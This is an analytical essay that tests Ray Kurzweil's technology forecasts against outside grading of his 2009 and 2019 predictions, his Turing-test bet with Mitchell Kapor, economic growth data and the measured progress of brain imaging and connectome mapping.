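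### How volunteers scored the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes the years 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to grade. Grading himself, he found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94 percent) on one count and 127 of 147 (86 percent) on another. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that a good deal depends on his credibility. Singularity University, which he founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training in exponentially advancing technologies.

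Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the first large attempt at an outside check. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first judged ten predictions picked at random and found five at least partly true. He then recruited nine volunteers to rate the book's 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer rated every prediction. Of the nine volunteers' ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of ratings true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

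Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported, since none of the outside scores comes close to Kurzweil's own. Whether he is an acceptable prognosticator is harder to judge. Armstrong argued that even 30 percent is much better than chance for specific predictions, but nobody had asked other forecasters in 1999 to describe 2009 in the same detail, so there are no comparable scores. Some of the 172 predictions were also much easier than others. Armstrong counted "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as one prediction and the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional as another. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil received credit for one of the two even though intelligent roads were not in use.

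Predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. If computers fail to shrink into clothing and jewellery, every prediction about what people do with such computers fails too. Someone who counts a group of related failures as one error will get a much better score than someone who counts each sentence separately, which may explain part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and those of his graders. It cannot explain the whole gap, because grouping related predictions also reduces the number of successes.

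For 2019, Armstrong divided Kurzweil's description into 105 statements and asked for volunteers again. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 returned ratings and 24 rated every statement, for a total of 3,078 ratings. The results, as Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists them, were much worse:

| Rating | Share of ratings for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
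| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers were unanimous on five statements. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or simulated touch. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough to fool people about who was in the room, and an artificial sense of touch that was widely available and "fully convincing". His two most accurate statements were about society. He predicted that a human underclass would still be an issue and, though this was not obvious in 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded their every move.

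Kurzweil's forecasts may be running later the further ahead they look. His defenders often say he is right but early, meaning that his forecasts for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019 and those for 2019 will follow. The price of computing is late in this way, since the chips of 2025 match his curve for 2017, but it falls further behind the curve each year, so the delay is not constant. If events unfold at half the speed he expects, a twenty-year forecast will come true twenty years late, and his forecasts for the 2040s would come true in the second half of the century or later. He scored lower on his twenty-year forecasts than on his ten-year ones, which suggests something like this, although two data points cannot settle it.

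Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with technology. A price trend can show when something becomes affordable, but not whether people will want it. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The equipment was ready, but people preferred to meet in person. Both forecasts briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

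Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are stricter than most versions of the test.

A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge holds a two-hour text conversation with each foil and with the computer, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to appear human and may invent their life stories. The people involved must not have enhanced their intelligence with implants or outside computers.

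The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils. Even if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the second condition only 56 percent of the time.

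That makes a gap in the rules important. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not say how many the computer must pass. Judged on the ranking condition alone, a perfectly humanlike machine would pass at least one of three trials 92 percent of the time, but all three only 18 percent. The committee can fill in such details and would be wise to settle this one before the test begins.

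Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and the bet is still open. Either man can call for an earlier session if he finds the money for it. On the prediction site Metaculus, 525 forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a related question, about a long test with informed and hostile judges, the site's estimate was May 2029, about seven months before the bet's deadline, with a range from late 2026 to 2033.

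Winning the bet would be impressive, because Kurzweil committed himself to the date when few people took it seriously and accepted conditions that an ordinary chatbot demonstration would not meet. But a win would support his date for humanlike conversation, not the route he proposed. He expected engineers to get there by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and a language model could win the bet without anyone having done so.

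### From computers to brains and bodies

One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded some of the predictions himself, thought that Kurzweil consistently overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. By 2019 speech recognition and translation apps were in everyday use, but there was no sign of the carbon-nanotube chips that Kurzweil had expected to replace silicon. The merger needs new hardware inside a living body, so it belongs with his weaker forecasts, and the date for the interface has already slipped.

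His forecasts for computing and for the body also rest on different kinds of evidence. For computing he has a quantity that people have cared about and recorded for a century, and improving it is useful in itself. For nanorobots he relies on a trend in size. In the 2001 essay he says that technology is shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. Over three decades that is a factor of about 176, which would shrink a machine one millimetre across in 2000 to about six thousandths of a millimetre in 2030, roughly the size of a red blood cell. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast assumes that a machine keeps all its functions as it shrinks. A smaller transistor does the same job, usually faster, but a robot that has to move, find its position, draw power and send messages faces different physics at each size, which trends in the width of circuit features don't account for.

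Forecasts about the body also take longer to check than forecasts about chip speed, because researchers have to wait years to learn whether a treatment extends people's lives. In the 2024 interview Kurzweil said that medical progress gives people back about four months of life expectancy for every year they live, and that it will give back a full year at some point between 2029 and 2035. He gave no earlier figures from which to plot a trend.

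## Objections to projecting exponential growth

The most familiar objection to projecting exponential growth is that all growth eventually levels off.

### Whether growth must level off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that every exponential trend in the real world is the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes growth with the logistic function, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

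X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

In the logistic curve, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Early on, the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. By the time the exponential is 15 percent higher, the process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and has less than an eightfold increase left.

Modis argues that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. He estimates that US oil production was at about 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. His proposed forecasting rule is therefore that at most a 14-fold increase should remain once growth starts to look explosive.

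The rule is hard to use in advance because nobody knows the ceiling until growth has visibly slowed. At one doubling every two years, a 14-fold increase takes less than eight years, so if computers were already changing society in 1990, the rule implies that Moore's law should have ended before 2000. Modis instead puts the turning point for chips at about 2012 and says transistor counts can rise at most eightfold after that. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose 37-fold between 2016 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with such a low ceiling, although price-performance and transistor counts are different measures. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off temporarily at 33 percent of the population, but well over half of those people are now online.

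Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve but expects a new paradigm to take over. Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself form one larger S-curve. In his model, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end, so he treats shrinking product lifetimes as a sign of exhaustion. He applied this to Microsoft's operating systems, noting that Windows Vista lasted 57 percent as long as Windows XP. Kurzweil treats shrinking intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration. Which of them is right depends on how far growth is from its ceiling, and we can't determine that from the intervals alone.

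Kurzweil has a separate argument that the ceiling for computing is high. He calculates that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. This is a reason to think that much better computers are possible, but not that they will be affordable by a given date. American oil production shows how long a new method can take to overcome an S-curve. Output peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, until drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing and passed the old peak in 2018, almost fifty years later. A similar delay in computing would make a forecast for the 2030s wrong even if Kurzweil were right about the ceiling.

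### Milestones on a logarithmic chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book charts major events from the distant past to the present. The charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating all along.

Much of the pattern of shrinking gaps in these charts comes from how they are constructed. If an event happened T years ago, the next event on the list must have happened since then, so the gap between them can't be longer than T years. Only ancient events can therefore have enormous gaps after them.

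Suppose one notable event happens every year for 1,024 years, so there is no acceleration. A historian remembers recent events better and lists only those from 1,024, 512, 256 years ago and so on, down to 2 years and 1 year ago. The gaps between listed events halve each time, from 512 years down to 1, and form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1800 would have found events speeding up towards 1800.

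Modis compiled one of the data sets that Kurzweil uses, and he openly acknowledges its weaknesses. He collected 302 milestones from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Combining many lists reduces the influence of one author's taste, but it doesn't help if every author remembers recent events better. When someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list, he questioned whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He suggests that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern.

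A forecast from the same data has since failed. Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change each milestone brought, and the curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by infinite change within about two years. His alternative fit, which levels off, puts the next milestone in 2033. Whether recent AI systems count as an earlier milestone is a matter of judgement, and the same problem affects the original data.

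The writer Kevin Kelly makes a related point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. On an ordinary chart, the latest part of an exponential always looks nearly vertical. If someone extends the chart by a few decades, that part flattens and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. The algebra is simple:

2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t

An exponential curve has the same shape ten doublings later, only on a larger scale, so no date on it is special. Kelly describes how the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which had stopped about thirty years before the present. The extended chart put the singularity at the present day.

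Modis notes that an exponential curve has no "knee", the point at which growth becomes explosive, although Kurzweil often writes about one. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the apparent knee on an ordinary chart moves when the vertical scale changes.

Smooth growth can still cross an important threshold. Water heated at a steady rate boils at a particular moment, and computing that gets steadily cheaper can reach the point where a machine can do a person's work. Kurzweil therefore has to base his predicted date on a threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, and the milestone charts do little to support the date.

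### The rising cost of new ideas

Kurzweil's equations assume that each advance makes the next one easier in exact proportion. Economists have tested a similar assumption by comparing the rate of progress with the amount of research behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses Moore's law as a leading example. Chip density kept doubling at about the same rate, but maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

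Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher, fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. It declined by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research one counts. Lecture slides titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* list alternatives ranging from a factor of 8, on a narrow definition, to 347, when Intel's research stands in for the whole industry. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a summary by EdCentral.

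Adding research effort, N, to the general version of Kurzweil's growth equation shows what this means for him:

dW/dt = N · W^φ

The exponent, here called φ, again measures how much existing technology (W) helps to produce more, and Kurzweil sets it at 1. If φ is less than 1, technology can grow at a steady rate g only while N keeps rising:

g = (growth rate of N) / (1 − φ)

A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35 percent a year, and an 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years is about 6.7 percent a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives 1 − φ = 0.19, so φ is about 0.81 for chips. Even this small difference from Kurzweil's value of 1 matters. If effort (N) had stopped growing in 2014, the growth rate would have halved in about fifteen years, and each doubling would then have taken four years instead of two.

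The figures for the whole economy are much worse. If research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.3 percent a year, to sustain growth in income per person of about 2 percent, then 1 − φ is about 2.7 and φ is about −1.7. A negative exponent means that past discoveries make further improvement harder even in absolute terms. Chips may therefore be an unusually favourable case and a poor guide to how quickly other technologies will improve.

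Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. It estimates that chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s and that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first, which it finds unsurprising given the increase in density. On these figures, each researcher adds over a million times as much density as before. This is a fair objection to describing progress as "harder". *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same findings, adds that falling research productivity does not by itself imply stagnation.

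Neither reply resolves the problem with Kurzweil's mechanism. He argues that growth speeds up because resources increase, but the figures for Moore's law suggest that the industry needed more resources just to keep growth steady. The industry cannot keep multiplying its researchers by 18 every 43 years, because it would eventually run out of people.

### The acceleration that economists looked for

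In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. He thought productivity growth was just entering its explosive phase and argued that stock prices should triple once investors understood this. He also mocked forecasts for the US pension system that, by his account, assumed steady growth of 3.5 percent a year for fifty years.

If that 3.5 percent is the rate for 2000 and it doubles every decade, it would reach 7 percent in 2010, 14 percent in 2020 and 28 percent in 2030, averaging about 20 percent a year in the 2020s. Econlib (2005), an economics blog, discussed an essay that made a similar calculation for productivity, which would grow by 14 percent a year in the decade ending in 2025.

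US economic growth has not come close to 20 percent a year. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the economy shrank in 2020, rebounded by about 6 percent in 2021 and then grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year over the next three years. Kurzweil argues that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He cites an estimate that these improvements had been adding 1.5 percent a year to the value of existing goods, while statisticians counted only 0.5 percent. Adding the missing percentage point, or even several, would still leave growth far below 20 percent.

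In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs of acceleration. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, firms switch to ever cheaper computers and software so heavily that these take a growing share of total costs. Eventually the economy consists mostly of information technology producing more information technology, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly, such as labour, hold back growth.

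In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity at 1.25, holds the number of workers constant and lets capital become 10 percent more productive each year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. He then applies six tests to US data, counting growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Estimates close to 1 |
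| Faster productivity growth | Failed | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| A rising share of income for capital | Passed | At the recent pace, 80% around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Failed | A slow fall since 1960 |
| A rising share of information technology in capital | Passed | Dominance more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains showing up in other industries | Failed | No broad acceleration |

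The last test addresses Kurzweil's complaint about measurement. If computers were improving other industries in ways that statisticians had missed, those industries should seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this. The two tests that passed are weak support because the trends would take so long to matter. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* put information assets at only 6 or 7 percent of the capital stock.

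Nordhaus's projections to 2100 and beyond are the weakest part of his analysis. He extends current trends in a straight line, but the theory he is testing predicts that they will accelerate. His data also end in about 2015, before the recent growth in AI. Econlib asked how anyone could recognise the path to much faster growth until it had almost arrived, and Nordhaus's tests do not fully answer that question. Kurzweil cannot use this difficulty to defend his 2001 forecast, however, because he said that the acceleration was already visible.

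### Machines as researchers

Kurzweil's best reply to the economists is that if machines can do research, the supply of researchers can grow as quickly as the supply of computing.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that machines designing other machines would cause runaway growth in intelligence. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new machine would have about 70 percent of its designer's intelligence, and each later generation would be less capable than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, replies that Naam holds resources fixed. A capable machine could use thousands or millions of times more computing, and better hardware and software could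 accomplish more with each unit of computing.

The growth model shows how much this could matter. Epoch AI's figure for the recent improvement in AI chips, 49 percent a year, is about 40 percent in continuous terms. If machines did all research and their number grew at that rate, the model would give

g = 40 / 2.7 ≈ 15 percent a year

even with the very unfavourable exponent for the whole economy. That is close to the growth that Kurzweil expected by 2020.

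This result depends largely on machines doing all research tasks. If machines do 80 percent of the tasks instantly and people still do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole becomes at most five times faster. In the model, growth jumps and then drifts back towards its old rate, and technology ends up only about 1.8 times as advanced as it would have been. Nordhaus uses an aircraft with two pilots to show why the last step is different. Replacing one pilot doubles output per pilot, but replacing the second removes the limit altogether. The share of research tasks that machines perform is therefore weak evidence of an explosion while people remain essential to the rest.

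A better test is whether technology itself is improving faster. Epoch AI's figures show no acceleration in chips so far. But chips take years to design and bring to market, so those on sale in 2025 could have benefited only a little from recent AI systems. Faster progress in software would also not show up in these figures.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, published a report on whether AI could raise economic growth to about 30 percent a year. It judged such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", partly because a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back the rest. If Kurzweil relies on machine researchers to sustain his exponential trends, those machines must arrive before the brain interface, as they do in his 2024 book.

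## What brain scanning can record, and how fast it improves

Premise 2 extends the exponential trend from computing to brain scanning. In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030, scientists would be able to map every neuron, connection and synapse in the human brain. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that the speed, resolution and price-performance of brain scanning were all growing exponentially. He called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five years, or by 2027.

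"Brain scanning" can mean imaging a living brain from outside the skull, recording the activity of many individual neurons at once, or mapping the wiring of dead tissue under an electron microscope. These techniques measure different things and have improved at different rates, so progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others.

### Imaging a living brain from outside

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses strong magnets and radio waves to track oxygen in the blood. Active neurons consume oxygen, fresh blood flows in to replace it, and the scanner detects the change. The method covers the whole brain without surgery, but it measures neurons only indirectly, through blood. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single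 image. At a resolution of one millimetre, each point in the image combines tens of thousands of neurons.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, takes hundreds of readings a second, but the skull blurs the signal to about a centimetre, and an area that wide holds millions of neurons. Ultrasound can follow blood flow to within about a tenth of a millimetre, but bone weakens the sound badly, so surgeons may have to put a window in the skull.

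Whole-brain fMRI improved from a resolution of 1 millimetre in 2011 to 0.56 millimetres in 2023, or from one point per cubic millimetre to about six. Kurzweil expected resolution to double every year, which would have given about 4,000 points per cubic millimetre by 2023. Two studies give only a crude trend, but the gap is too wide to depend on the choice of studies.

Stronger magnets will not enable fMRI to record single neurons, because its signal comes from blood vessels. Even the most powerful scanners average over hundreds or thousands of neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that single-neuron MRI would need a new source of contrast. Kurzweil expected later generations of scanners to image the inside of synapses from outside the head. A typical synapse is about a thousand times narrower than the finest detail in an fMRI image.

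### Recording many neurons at once

Researchers have to get inside the skull to record individual neurons. An electrode picks up the voltage spike a neuron produces when it fires, with timing accurate to less than a millisecond, but only from nearby neurons. Calcium imaging covers many more. Researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing neuron, then watch the tissue through a microscope. The glow changes slowly, so this method often misses individual spikes.

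Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and calcium imaging has recorded about a million in the mouse cortex, at two images a second. In people, surgeons have recorded only up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Calcium imaging is not an option for people because it would require genetically engineering the patient's brain.

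In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of simultaneously recorded neurons had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) uses the same figure for wired electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the doubling time at roughly five years and say that optical methods have since sped up the growth. They also track the number of neurons multiplied by the number of readings per second, which has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years.

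The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so the million-neuron record has to grow 86,000-fold. That takes more than 16 doublings, or about 80 years if each doubling takes five years and 115 years if each takes seven. On the broader measure, which has improved faster, a recording of the whole human brain would arrive around 2080.

Kording was more hopeful than his trend suggested. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) compared molecular biology with chip manufacturing and thought molecular biology might advance even faster than computers. One proposal is a "ticker tape" inside each neuron. An enzyme would copy a known strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the neuron is active, leaving a record that scientists could read later. This would avoid most of the hardware, but by 2013 nobody had made it work in neurons.

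The trends may also run into physical limits. Marblestone and colleagues calculated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. The brain has about 75 million neurons, so even one bit per reading comes to 75 billion bits a second. Compression would help, since it can shrink the record of a neuron that fires five times a second about twentyfold. The equipment's heat and volume are harder to reduce. They assume that it may warm the tissue by at most 2°C, which allows about 40 milliwatts for the whole brain, and may displace at most 1 percent of the brain's volume.

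Dividing that among 75 million neurons leaves each one with half a billionth of a watt and a cube of space less than four thousandths of a millimetre across. Any device inside the brain, including Kurzweil's nanorobots, would have to stay within the same limits. Microscopes outside the brain avoid these limits but cannot image deep into it, because tissue scatters light. The deepest-reaching ones image to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres, while the human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

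Marblestone and colleagues call these limits first approximations, and they leave out some of the ways a brain sheds heat. But they found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude. By September 2025, still nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

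Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution will probably never be possible. That conclusion is stronger than the physics supports. Marblestone and colleagues found that tiny implants that send out data by ultrasound or infrared light might work if electronics become far more efficient.

### Mapping the wiring of dead tissue

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and then people correct its mistakes.

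The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Electron microscopes achieved finer resolution than that in the 1930s. The improvement since then has been in speed, which makes Kurzweil's emphasis on rising resolution misleading for connectomes. In 2001 he cited a plan to scan a mouse's nervous system at just under 200 nanometres and called this very close to the resolution needed. Scanning at 20 nanometres would take a thousand times as many points.

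| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 | About 50 million |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 523 million |

The cortex maps are much less finished than the fly map. People have proofread the whole fly map, but they had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human map when it was published. In the mouse map, they had corrected about 1,700 nerve fibres by January 2025. The rest is uncorrected software tracing, which contains errors. The images of the human sample take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes), and the mouse project generated more than a petabyte.

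In 2025 researchers published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with about 166,000 neurons. Several groups have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, and are still correcting their tracings of the neurons. The next target for mice is 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, the cost has halved about every five years over four decades. The trend is exponential, as Kurzweil predicted, but much slower than the yearly doubling he assumed.

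### From one cubic millimetre to a human brain

The human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Scaling up the 2024 sample gives a rough idea of the job:

| | Human sample | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Neurons | 16,000 | 86 billion |
| Image data | 1.4 petabytes | About 1.6 million petabytes |
| Proofreading, at 3.5 hours per neuron | 28 person-years | 150 million person-years |
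| Cost, at $100 per neuron | $1.6 million | $8.6 trillion |

The last two rows are the least certain. The $100 figure comes from zebrafish larvae, and a human neuron is larger and has more connections to trace. But about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and should take much less than 3.5 hours each. The data estimate is more certain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate 2 to 2.8 million petabytes at a uniform resolution of 10 nanometres, although compression might reduce that by a factor of up to 128. They also cite an estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

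Kurzweil estimated the information from a brain scan at a few petabytes. That is reasonable for a finished list of 100 trillion connections, but it leaves out the images needed to make the list. The human sample required about nine megabytes of images for each synapse the software found.

Going from one cubic millimetre to a whole human brain would take about 20 doublings of capacity. If capacity doubled every year from 2024, a human connectome would be possible in about 2044. To meet Kurzweil's date of 2030, capacity would have to double every four months.

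Faster methods are being developed. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. One group enlarged mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, about 90,000 microscopes would still need a decade to image a whole human brain, but light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and the method is new.

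X-ray scanning is much quicker. An international group called SYNAPSE has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a human brain in a little over two years of continuous work. Its resolution of 300 nanometres shows cells and long fibres but not individual synapses. A scan that people would call a map of the human brain could therefore exist near Kurzweil's date but lack detail he said it would include.

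Artificial intelligence is the best reason to expect progress on connectomes to outpace its past trend. A 2023 estimate put proofreading at more than 95 percent of the cost of a connectome. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest software makes at most a tenth as many of the key errors, which cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Machines are speeding up research here, though microscopes still have to photograph every section.

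### The comparison with the genome project

Kurzweil responds to such large numbers by citing the human genome project, which finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule despite its early critics' doubts. The example does show that a project's early pace can be a very poor guide to when it will end. Sequencing could speed up so much because the work was repetitive, so better machines made nearly all of it faster. Much of connectomics is repetitive in the same way.

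Mapping a human brain is a far bigger job than sequencing a genome, however. A genome of three billion letters fits in less than a gigabyte, while the images of one brain would take up about two trillion times as much space. The genome project cost about $3 billion. For a human connectome to cost the same, the price per neuron would have to fall almost 3,000-fold. That takes between 11 and 12 halvings, or about 60 years at the historical rate. If the price halved every year instead, it would fall that far by about 2037. The price of sequencing dropped sharply a few years after the genome project ended, when laboratories switched to a new kind of machine. Expansion microscopy could bring a similar drop for connectomes, but nobody can predict when by extrapolating from past prices.

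A brain can be cut up only once, so a lost section leaves a gap in every fibre that ran through it. A laboratory that botches one stretch of a genome can sequence it again, because the white cells in a blood sample contain many copies. People's genomes are also nearly identical, so one reference sequence is useful for everyone, but synapses differ from person to person, so a second brain has to be mapped almost from scratch.

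### What a scan has to capture

How much these differences matter depends on the purpose of the scan. Premise 3 needs only the brain's general methods, and for those, researchers can combine data from many individuals. A 2024 model of the zebrafish brainstem is a good example. Its wiring came from about 3,000 neurons in one fish, and the team tested it against activity recorded in 20 other fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to the position of the eye. The mouse sample is valuable for the same reason, since researchers had recorded about 75,000 neurons in that animal's visual cortex before they cut it up. Work like this can proceed one region at a time, long before anyone maps a whole human brain. (Whether it adds up to an understanding of the brain is a separate question.)

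Copying a person is much more demanding. Zanichelli and colleagues take their standard from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

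It is hard to decide how much detail a brain model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and how connections change with experience. A model at the top of these scales has a complete and verified connectome, divides each neuron into separate compartments, and includes the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. Nobody knows how far along each scale a faithful copy has to be. Supporting cells, hormones or individual proteins may matter, and the researchers regard this as a question for experiments.

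Kurzweil's list of what to record for uploading includes the contents of every cell and the concentration of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. He wrote that anyone examining a frozen brain slice by slice could readily see all of this. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and synapses but very little of their chemistry, which helps determine how strong each connection is. Expansion microscopy can now label about 20 proteins in the same tissue. The mouse brain contains at least 500 kinds of peptide alone, about half of them the sort that neurons use as signals.

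Recordings of the living brain could supply some of the information that a wiring diagram leaves out, but for a human brain they will cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Even complete recordings might not be enough, because many different combinations of connection strengths can produce the same activity. To tell these combinations apart, experimenters stimulate chosen neurons and watch how the others respond, but they cannot do this neuron by neuron in a living person. One group has run a simulation with 86 billion neurons, tuned until its activity across the cortex correlated at 0.75 with fMRI data. The group estimated the wiring from MRI-based averages over blocks three millimetres wide, so the match is almost no evidence of whether any particular connection is right.

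Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way to make up for the missing recordings. Researchers would map and record the complete nervous systems of the same individual worms, fish and flies, learn from them how structure determines activity, and apply those rules to the wiring of larger brains. If that works, a sufficiently detailed scan of a dead brain might be enough to copy a person. The rules would have to work for a brain hundreds of thousands of times larger than a fly's, and for the features that distinguish one person from another, which cannot be learned from averages across animals. Uploading depends on extending the rules that far. Adding hardware to a living brain requires a working connection to a great many of its neurons, but not a complete copy of the brain.

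## The complexity brake: whether more data brings understanding of the brain

Even a complete map of a human brain would not be enough for premise 3. Engineers would still have to work out the brain's methods from the map and turn them into software. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, doubted they could do this on Kurzweil's schedule, although he had funded a brain-research institute in Seattle. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave their reasons in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011.

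### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers only run today's programs faster, so human-level AI also needs better programs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), which reconstructs their argument premise by premise, lists three ways to get better programs. Researchers could develop a detailed theory of the brain, duplicate a brain without such a theory, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

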